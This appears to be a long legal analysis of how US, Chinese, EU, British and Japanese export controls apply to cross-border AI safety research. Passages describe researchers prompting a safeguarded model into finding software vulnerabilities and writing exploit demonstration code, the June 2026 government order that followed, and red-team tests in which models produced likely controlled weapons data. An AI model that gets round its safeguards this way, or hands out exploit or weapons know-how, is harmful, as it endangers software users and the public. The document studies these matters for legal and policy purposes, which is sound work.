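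The institute may also ask for deeper tests, such as examining the model's internal calculations or retraining it and looking at the result. If everything happens on the company's servers and the testers see only scores, the company has a good case that it has released nothing. If the testers can download the retrained model, the company can no longer rely on the opinions. A stream of internal measurements falls between these cases. It might reveal technology, depending on how much an engineer could learn from it about producing such a model. BIS has not published an answer.

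Structured access also requires the institute to trust the company. From London, the institute can't easily confirm that the model behind the interface is the one the company will release, or that nobody has adjusted it for the test. That alone gives an independent evaluator good reason to want the weights. The company has to plan in case BIS or Congress requires a license for API access, perhaps in the middle of a test.

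## Who receives the knowledge, and orders aimed at one company

The fourth step is to ask who will receive the knowledge and what they will do with it. This step matters a great deal for AI because most unpublished research is EAR99 and passes the second step easily. The government can also write to one company and require a license for a named item from that moment on. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and the company switched off its two most powerful models worldwide.

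### Recipients on a list

The Entity List names foreign organizations and individuals that BIS regards as a threat to US national security or foreign policy. For each one, BIS specifies which items need a license and how it will judge applications. For many Chinese entries, it requires a license for everything subject to the EAR, including an EAR99 training method, and usually denies it. A sender who never checked the list can still face a civil penalty.

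Several Chinese universities are on the list. Beihang University in Beijing, which specializes in aerospace, has been on it since 2001. An American researcher can discuss published work with a Beihang professor but may need a license to email the unpublished data behind it.

In September 2025 BIS published a rule that would extend the restrictions on listed organizations to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a separately incorporated company owned by a listed university is not automatically covered, although its ownership is a reason for caution. A laboratory that is a department of the university shares the university's status.

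Finding no match on the list is also weaker evidence than it used to be. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported by S&P Global (2026).

### Forbidden uses and help from US persons

With a few exceptions for allied countries, the EAR require a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles and drones. Section 744.22 also requires a license for any item if the exporter knows that it is for military intelligence in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. A *military-intelligence end user* is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of such a country's armed forces or national guard. For China, the separate rule on ordinary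 military uses covers only certain listed items, so it doesn't normally apply to an EAR99 method.

Another rule, section 744.6, restricts what "US persons" do, whether or not they send anything that is subject to the EAR. Without a license, they may not support the weapons programs or military-intelligence uses described above. Support includes any service or employment that the person knows may assist those programs or uses. An American engineer who helps a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt openly released model weights therefore needs a license, even though the weights are exempt. In May 2025, BIS warned in guidance that helping to train AI models for such users can count as support.

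"US person" here means US citizens and green-card holders anywhere, US companies, and anyone physically in the United States. Wen, the Chinese citizen on the California safety team, therefore counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled technology, but as a US person when she advises someone else.

### What the sender must know

Most end-use controls apply only if the sender has *knowledge* of the forbidden use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS calls a suspicious fact a "red flag". A sender who sees no red flags may generally rely on the recipient's account, but a sender who sees one must investigate it and cannot tell the sales staff to stop asking questions.

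Suppose the American company wants to send its unpublished method for detecting deception to a laboratory at the Beijing university. It first needs the university's address, the names of the laboratory and main researchers, and the university's full name in both Chinese and English, because translations vary. It can then search the Consolidated Screening List, which combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. One of these is the Unverified List, which names organizations that BIS has been unable to check. Exporters may not use license exceptions for anyone on it, and they must get a signed statement about how an item will be used before sending one that needs no license.

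If the search finds nothing, the company must still consider what it knows about the laboratory. Military funding, a title such as "national defense key laboratory", or a request to leave a colleague's name out of the paperwork would be a red flag. The company should ask who pays for the project, who will see the method and what they will use it for, and keep a record of the answers. If a civilian science fund pays and the laboratory wants to test an open chatbot, the company can probably send the method without a license. If an intelligence unit of the Chinese military pays, the company needs a license, even though the method is the same and the laboratory sincerely wants safer models.

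The knowledge standard works better for a centrifuge part than for a general method, which has thousands of possible uses. The possibility that a Chinese intelligence officer will one day read the method does not amount to a high probability. But a sender in California has no practical way to check what happens to a file after it arrives.

### Letters to a single company

BIS can send a company an *is-informed letter*, which tells it that it needs a license for a named transfer, even if the company hasn't noticed a risk. After that, the company can't argue that it didn't know. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department keeps these letters private, has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and often follows them with public restrictions. Nvidia received one in 2025,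 according to HSF Kramer.

BIS can issue the letters quickly partly because fewer officials have to agree. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's order to the researchers' report.

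The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's requirement for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the two models. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to any foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

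Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. It had less than 90 minutes to do so, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order covered allies as well as rivals, and President Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

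### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. He dropped the license requirement for organizations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the annex. Anthropic said the organizations it could now serve were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

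On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

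He reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he gave no criteria for reinstating it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic published some practical details itself. It committed to give officials early access to certain models and their safeguards, notify them of significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

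### The government's case and the company's

The government argued that it had acted against a dangerous model after persuasion failed. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a similar account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Kessler later testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

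Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The company objected that if every company had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. This and Sacks's account could both be true if officials approved the launch and changed their minds when they saw Amazon's report.

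Anthropic has the better evidence about the bypass itself. It found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Neither Lutnick's letter nor Kessler's reported testimony included technical findings to counter this evidence.

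The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and outsiders found a gap in them within three days. By the time the order ended, nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

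Some critics suspected a different motive because the Department of War had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. The company's challenge to that designation was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for, or diverted to, military intelligence in the listed countries.

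The first provision lists informing a person that a license is required as an example of an interim control, so the form of the letter was sound. But the provision applies to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked whether the department had followed the required process. Kessler later answered that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary. His answer is reasonable as a description of ordinary is-informed letters, and it helps the department under section 744.22(b). It gives much less support under the first provision, which an export control expert told Reuters the department had never used before.

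### A model as the controlled item

Earlier rules, such as the deleted entry 4E091, covered weights. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. In the legal sense, technology must relate to some other item, and Lutnick did not identify any item that required Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

This matters less if Anthropic sends the weights abroad. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including software, so BIS could probably require a license to export the weights, whatever kind of item they are. Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit for export control law. But a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. It would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

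### Access as an export

The order would affect ordinary customers only if using a model counts as receiving it, a view BIS had rejected in its cloud opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, so the company has released none of them. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

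The department's best reply is that access to a model can in effect transfer some of its abilities through *distillation*, in which someone sends the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule still leaves object code out. That answer is strong for foreign users in California but weaker for users abroad, whom the exclusion does not cover.

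Another theory, which the essay also credits to Rozenshtein, is that an answer containing controlled know-how can itself be an export. This would justify requiring the company to block such answers. But to justify cutting off every foreigner, including those who want help with a spreadsheet, the government would have to show that the company's filters did not work.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access at all, Gizmodo reported. Lutnick had used the existing definitions of an export, and if using a chatbot doesn't meet them, Anthropic could lawfully have left its customers connected. But Anthropic was unlikely to test that reading with 90 minutes to act and a threat of prosecution.

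### A worldwide rule built on a few countries

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, yet Lutnick required a license for every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

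The government can argue from the word "diversion" that a ban limited to Russian customers would not stop a Russian agent from using an account opened in Canada. It has used worldwide controls on advanced chips for a similar reason. But an anonymous subscriber poses a much greater risk of diversion than a British government institute, and the letter applied the same restrictions to both.

### The Legion lawsuit and later policy

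Anthropic didn't sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American legal technology company with employees in Canada. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that the model and its outputs were protected "informational materials". The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

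Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, and the case has produced no reported ruling. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion's best answer would be that Lutnick expressly reserved the option to reimpose the requirement. Courts are wary of letting a defendant end a lawsuit by stopping conduct it remains free to resume.

No similar order against another AI developer has become public, but the letters are confidential, so this is weak evidence that none exists. No general export rule covers AI models, and the November 2026 rule on chips and servers did not change the June theory of model access. Instead, a voluntary system has developed, backed by the threat of another letter. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to show the government certain models up to 30 days before release, and expressly stated that it created no mandatory licensing requirement.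 Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary system. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

The episode may also change what companies ask their users. HSF Kramer noted that while the order was in force, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With this data, it could respond to another order by cutting off only foreigners. Such a ban would be easier to sustain because American users would keep their access.

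### Who was left to repair the fault

Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein warned that a control on the models could block some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. AI companies employ many foreign specialists, and the order barred them from the models until the company had a license. The June 26 exemption let Anthropic's foreign staff regain access to Mythos 5 but did not cover Fable 5, the version whose safeguards needed repair.

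Anthropic still made the repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. A foreign employee might have worked on the classifier without a license, but could not have tested it on Fable 5.

Outside testers faced the same obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order required it to get a license, like any other foreign body. Amazon could probably have sent the institute its prompts, because they were not part of either model, but the institute could not have run them on Fable 5 to check whether the fault was real or the repair had worked.

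The government can reply that it had no faster tool. An ordinary regulation with public comment takes months, the June 2 framework was voluntary, and according to the officials, Anthropic had already refused to pause. BIS could have used its temporary class for new items, which Mayer Brown suggests for the future, but it would first have had to write a technical definition that covered the dangerous models and no others. Just Security concludes that without broader safety regulation, the department may have only private directives to use. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

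That reply is a better reason for acting quickly than for barring everyone. Anthropic knew which of its employees were foreign, and the government knew who the British testers were. Lutnick could have exempted both groups in the first letter without reopening the models to anonymous users. He might have wanted time to check the company's protections against insiders, but he could have licensed a small repair team by name in the meantime.

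## What Chinese, European and other countries' laws add

Another government may object to an exchange even if the US does not, so the fifth step is to check the law of every country from which someone sends something. A US license to send a method to the Beijing university does not authorize the university to send back an improved version. That reply is an export from China, and if the university copies in the British institute, the reply may also be a reexport of American technology. Receiving information seldom requires a license, so each partner should mainly check what it sends, but in joint research every partner soon sends something.

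### China's two systems

China regulates transfers of AI knowledge through two sets of rules. In *AI 企业出海（三）*, the lawyers 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) describe them as parallel but not fully overlapping.

The older set belongs to trade law. Under the Foreign Trade Law and a regulation on technology imports and exports, the Ministry of Commerce keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which require an export license. Other technologies can be exported freely, but the parties must register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The regulation defines a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. This includes transfers of trade secrets and technical services, so the definition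 can cover much joint research.

The second set is the Export Control Law of 2020 and its rules on dual-use items, which are closer to the EAR. The law covers controlled items and their related technical data. It applies when a controlled item leaves China and when a Chinese person or organization provides one to a foreigner, so as worded it can apply to a transfer within a Beijing laboratory. The government can temporarily control an unlisted item for up to two years and then extend the control. Exporters also need a license for an unlisted item if they know, or should know, that it may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

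China has begun to apply its dual-use rules abroad. Geopolitechs compares one clause to the American rules on foreign-made products, though the Chinese ministry "may" require compliance and does not always do so. Chambers (2026) describes two 2025 announcements that used this power for rare earths and extended it to foreign companies and technology transfers. China soon suspended both announcements.

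A safety method with no military use can still fall under China's catalogue, because the catalogue also serves to keep valuable know-how in the country. Since 2020 it has restricted personalized recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) defend the newest additions partly as a way to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

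### Announcement No. 48

Those additions come from Announcement No. 48, which the commerce and science ministries issued on October 16, 2026. It proposes 40 technologies for the catalogue (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI (large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing), and the others concern medicine and solar power. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) lists 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted.

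The public could comment until November 15. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) found no final list on October 28, and none appears to have been published by early December. A sender should still check the ministry's website on the day of sending, since a final list could apply at once. The July 2025 revision took effect on publication, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the "Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted"* (2025).

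One part of the announcement is already in force. Since October 16, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has had to register the export with the ministry first, even if the transfer had already begun. The duty applies in four cases:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- the exporter licenses or otherwise authorizes its use abroad;
- the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity;
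- the ministry expressly requires registration, for example by a notice.

The exporter has to name the recipient, destination, technology, its use and the expected price. Token Runner points out that registration is not a license. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, says officials want to know in advance what companies plan to export. It reports that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

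The third case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 China's investment-security office ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, credits the affair with pushing the new controls forward. The office used its powers over foreign investment, not the catalogue. Even so, a researcher who takes unpublished Chinese work to a company in Singapore may still be subject to Chinese controls.

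### Which models the draft would restrict

The draft item on large models covers their core technology, which is broader than the weights. It would require a license if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "globally leading" level, which a note defines as the top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

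The United States used the first number in its now-deleted entry for model weights, but that entry did not depend on a parameter count or a ranking.

Suppose a Beijing company has trained a model with 400 billion parameters using 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The model is 4 percent below the first threshold and has a fifth of the parameters needed for the second. If it ranks eighth in the world, the company still needs a license to export its core technology. If stronger rivals push it down to fourteenth six months later, the company no longer needs one, even though the model is unchanged. Participants in a year-long project would have to check the ranking before each transfer. Rankings also differ between public evaluations, so the same model might be eighth on one and fifteenth on another.

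The parameter test covers a different kind of model, one that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Training a model with two trillion parameters, 100 billion of them in use at a time, on 40 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a quarter of the first threshold, but the model has exactly enough parameters to meet the second.

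Read literally, the ranking test does not apply to an unreleased model, including one used in safety work, because the model has no place in a public ranking. Only the other two tests apply. The same model could need a license once it is released and evaluated, even though outsiders would by then know much more about what it can do. Officials might reject this reading if a developer deliberately kept a model out of the rankings.

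Two further items depend on training data regardless of the model's size, so a small medical model could face a stricter rule than a much larger chatbot. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category, would need a license.

According to 荣, one of the draft's separate tests for agents covers technology for coordinating at least 60 agents at once, if the team takes no more than twice as long as a single agent and its members agree at least 85 percent of the time. A laboratory that studies how large teams of agents go wrong might build such a system with no commercial aim. The draft would prohibit exporting high-performance agents designed or mainly used for critical infrastructure, defense or core government work.

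### API access, deployment abroad and open release

谢 and 黄 report that the ministry's spokesperson gave a general test for Chinese companies offering models abroad, which is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. A company does not export a restricted model's technology by offering the model through an API, app, website or online software service, or by putting a lightweight version on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export, but the company can expect an automatic license if the servers are its own overseas cloud.

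The British institute could therefore test a restricted Chinese model by API without a Chinese export license, but the developer would need one to send the institute the weights. The Chinese position on this is clearer than American law has been since the June 2026 order to Anthropic. However, the spokesperson spoke only about restricted models, so it is unclear whether API access would also be allowed for a model in the prohibited class, such as one trained on core data.

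The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, fewer than the second test requires, but ranks in the global top ten. The controls would not apply to it because DeepSeek has already published the full weights under a permissive license. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than two trillion parameters and is closed, so this exemption does not cover it.

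According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft does not affect models that are already open, and future open releases would get automatic licenses. The ministry promises to grant these almost immediately, but developers would still have to apply, so officials would learn of a release before the public did. As the ministry has worded it, the Chinese exemption begins only when the work is public, unlike the American one. A Chinese author who emails an unpublished manuscript to a co-author in London therefore cannot safely rely on it.

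玉渊谭天's commentary argues that this openness improves safety. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so universities and governments anywhere can use open weights to reproduce a safety problem and build tools against it. This is true of open models, and it is better than having to ask a company for access. But it does not help with closed or unreleased models, and an attacker can remove the safeguards from open weights as easily as a tester can.

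### Unpublished safety know-how

Suppose the Beijing university has worked with a Chinese company on its top-ten model and has two unpublished results. One is a monitor for deceptive answers. The other is a training method that makes the model both more honest and more capable.

The ministry has not explained whether safety methods count as a model's core technology. The training method probably does, since it is part of how the company makes the model. The case for excluding the monitor is stronger, because a foreign partner could not use it to build a comparable model. That case is weaker if explaining the monitor also reveals the model's design.

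For the registration duty, none of the first three cases seems to fit a professor who discusses an unfinished idea on a call, because she transfers no ownership and authorizes no use. If she sends the American company the finished training method to try, she has arguably authorized its use abroad, even if she charges nothing.

华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the statement in which the spokesperson offers automatic licenses for exports needed for joint research with overseas resources and for work on international standards. The government promises further help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The spokesperson also offered talks with all countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. These measures do not exempt safety research, but a safety project could fit the joint-research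 category.

Researchers who study cyberattacks would face more difficulty. The draft would prohibit exporting technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and would restrict exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Safety testers build both to find out whether a model could help a hacker. Automatic licensing would not help with the first, because prohibited technology cannot be licensed. A Chinese team could still report that a model had written malware in, say, 30 of 100 trials, since that number alone transfers no technique, but it could not export the system that produced the malware.

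### Chinese data and secrecy laws

Chinese law can prohibit sending test results abroad even when no export control covers them. China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives the strictest protection to core data, which concern national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests. Important data need a government security assessment before they leave China. Under rules of March 2024, data from academic cooperation need no assessment if they include neither important data nor personal information. Under the same rules, a holder need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them to or have publicly classified it as important.

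Chinese law sets separate thresholds for personal information. A test that uses real conversations may reveal users' health or finances, which the law treats as sensitive. A university that sends abroad sensitive information about even a few people generally needs a standard contract with the recipient or an official certification. It can mostly avoid this requirement by sending scores and invented examples instead of the original conversations.

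State secrets are harder to plan for, because outsiders cannot see the full list of what is secret. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. It also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. An institution that needs to share a state secret in foreign cooperation must get approval and sign a confidentiality agreement. The Anti-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, goes further and protects documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase with no clear limits. Test results for a public chatbot should raise little concern. If the university has tested a model that a ministry or a power company uses, the same kind of result may show an enemy where to attack, and the researchers need official advice before they discuss it with anyone abroad.

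A 2021 Chinese regulation forbids anyone who finds an undisclosed vulnerability in a network product from disclosing it to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider. If the safeguard flaw in the American company's agent software counts as such a vulnerability, the Beijing university may report it to the company but not to the British institute. A prompt that only gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse may not count, for much the same reasons as under the American rules on intrusion software. The company could then tell the institute if US law allows it, but the university should not ask it to, because officials might see that as indirect disclosure by the university.

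### The European Union

Under the EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821), conveying listed technology to someone outside the EU by email or telephone is an export, and so is making it available to them electronically. A French laboratory that puts a controlled file on a shared drive for a partner in Beijing may therefore have exported it before anyone opens it, whereas a release under the EAR requires someone to see the contents. Sharing the file with a laboratory in Berlin normally needs no license, because the EU restricts transfers between member states only for the most sensitive items.

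Separate rules cover *technical assistance*, which includes advice, training and passing on working skills, including by speech. Anyone giving assistance related to a listed item needs a license if the authorities have warned them that the item may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If they already know of such a use, they must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a license. The rules exempt assistance to a few close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and assistance that passes on only public information or basic research.

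The EU has no general deemed-export rule. A Chinese engineer who lives and works in Paris can read a controlled file there without a license, but taking it to Beijing on his laptop would be an export. The technical assistance rules apply to help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU, but only if the item and its use meet the rules' other conditions.

The regulation lets national authorities require a license for unlisted technology because of a weapons-related or military use, much as BIS can. An exporter that knows of such a use has to report it and wait for a decision. Member states can also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, so a researcher in the Netherlands may face a rule that does not exist in Portugal.

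### Britain

Britain's rule on electronic transfers is similar to the EU's. An institute researcher who describes listed technology by telephone to a colleague in California is exporting it from Britain, even if the colleague's government would welcome the information.

Britain controls a transfer within the country only if the sender knows, or officials have warned, that the technology is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction abroad. Otherwise, a Chinese employee of the institute can access controlled British technology in London without an export license. Britain does some screening earlier, by requiring researchers and postgraduate students of many nationalities, including Chinese, to have a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before they can get a visa to work or study in sensitive subjects.

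The government can require a license for unlisted items because of weapons-related uses. Since 2022 it can also require one, by informing the exporter, for items intended for the military, police or security forces of certain countries, including China.

UK ministers can also block deals over assets, including intellectual property, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which is separate from export law. In July 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. An agreement that gives a foreign partner rights over an unpublished safety method could face the same review, even if no control list mentions the method.

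### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act used to control the release of listed technology within Japan only when the recipient was a non-resident. A foreigner generally became a resident after six months in the country or on starting a job there, and colleagues could then share controlled technology with them freely.

Since May 2022, the economy ministry has also required a license for releases to residents under strong foreign influence. The rule covers three groups:

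- people who work for a foreign government or company and are under its direction;
- people who get large financial benefits from a foreign government, in practice a quarter or more of their income;
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

The rule applies to Japanese citizens too. A Japanese professor who earns 30 percent of her income from a foreign government's talent program may need a license to receive listed technology, while a Chinese engineer with an ordinary job in Tokyo and no such ties does not. These ties are a better measure of risk than nationality, but they are harder to check. Universities rely largely on what their staff declare, so they can miss people who hide foreign contracts, the very people the rule is meant to catch.

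### Four systems compared

| | Knowledge covered | Exemption for research | Foreigners at home | Power over unlisted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (EAR) | Technology and software; listed items need a license most often | Published work, and fundamental research that the team is free to publish | A release counts as an export to the person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency | End-use controls, letters to single companies, temporary listing |
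| China | Catalogue: listed civilian know-how. Export Control Law: dual-use technology, services and data | Draft catalogue: technology already public; automatic licenses for new open releases and some joint research | Catalogue: no rule, because the technology must leave China. Export Control Law: providing a controlled item to a foreigner counts | Temporary controls, end-use controls, notices requiring registration |
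| European Union | Listed technology and software; technical assistance for weapons-related or certain military uses | Public information and basic scientific research | No general rule; some assistance to temporary visitors | End-use controls and national measures |
| Britain | Listed technology and software; assistance for weapons of mass destruction | Public information and basic scientific research | Only for weapons of mass destruction abroad; visa screening | End-use controls; review of deals over intellectual property |

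Several of these rules can apply to one video call. Suppose the three partners discuss a controlled American method, and a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins from the institute's office in London. When the company's engineer explains the method, she exports it to Britain and to China. If the institute's director later explains it to his Chinese colleague, British law will usually allow this, but the American rule on deemed reexports may still apply. When the professor in Beijing suggests an improvement drawn from a restricted Chinese model, she has to consider the catalogue. Even if the institute held a second call without the professor, it could still need American permission to share the method with the colleague in its own office.

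## Getting permission, and the case of testing models for weapons knowledge

The sixth step, getting permission, may take longer than a safety test allows. Suppose the American company has six weeks before a release to find out whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It needs biologists who can tell a working method from a plausible mistake, and four of the best it can find were born abroad. One is British and works at the institute in London. A Brazilian on a work visa and a Chinese citizen with a green card both live in California. The fourth is a professor at the Beijing university.

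### What the testers pass to one another

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy*, the EAR place controls on technology for producing or disposing of listed pathogens and toxins. A question about how to produce a disease-causing organism may fall under that description, while a question about the disease's symptoms does not. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, show how these controls can affect ordinary testing, even if everyone involved works for an American company in the United States.

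Testers need specific questions because a model can give a plausible answer to a vague one without having the relevant knowledge. But the more specific a question and its answer key are, the more they reveal about how to make a weapon.

The model's answers can be controlled technology too. The legal definitions depend on what the information is for, so they apply whether an engineer or a model wrote it. A model trained only on public text can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested publicly available models from four American developers on several categories of military technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model produced information that probably counts as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The testers asked directly,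 without trying to get around safeguards. An ITAR expert judged the answers, but nobody built anything to check whether they were accurate.

An expert's corrections may be the most sensitive part of the test. If a model gets one step wrong, the method fails, but a note explaining the mistake could make it work. If the British biologist writes such a note from her own knowledge and sends it to California, she is not exporting anything from the United States, though she may need a British license. If the company then shows her note to the Brazilian, it is releasing the information to a foreign person under American law.

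### Which of the experts need a license

Until December 2023, the company would have needed a license to share listed pathogen technology with a foreigner from any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then dropped the requirement for most of this technology when it goes to members of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates chemical and biological controls. *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) reports that BIS approved about 1,000 license applications for such items to member countries in 2021 and denied none. Technology for a few toxins that the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers still needs a license for every destination.

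The ITAR are stricter. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, along with related technical data, and require authorization to transfer either to almost any foreign person.

| Expert | Most listed pathogen technology (EAR) | Military biological data (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| British, in London | No license | Authorization needed |
| Brazilian on a work visa in California | License needed, because Brazil is not in the Australia Group | Authorization needed |
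| Chinese citizen with a green card | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |
| Professor in Beijing | License needed, with stricter review | Policy of denial |

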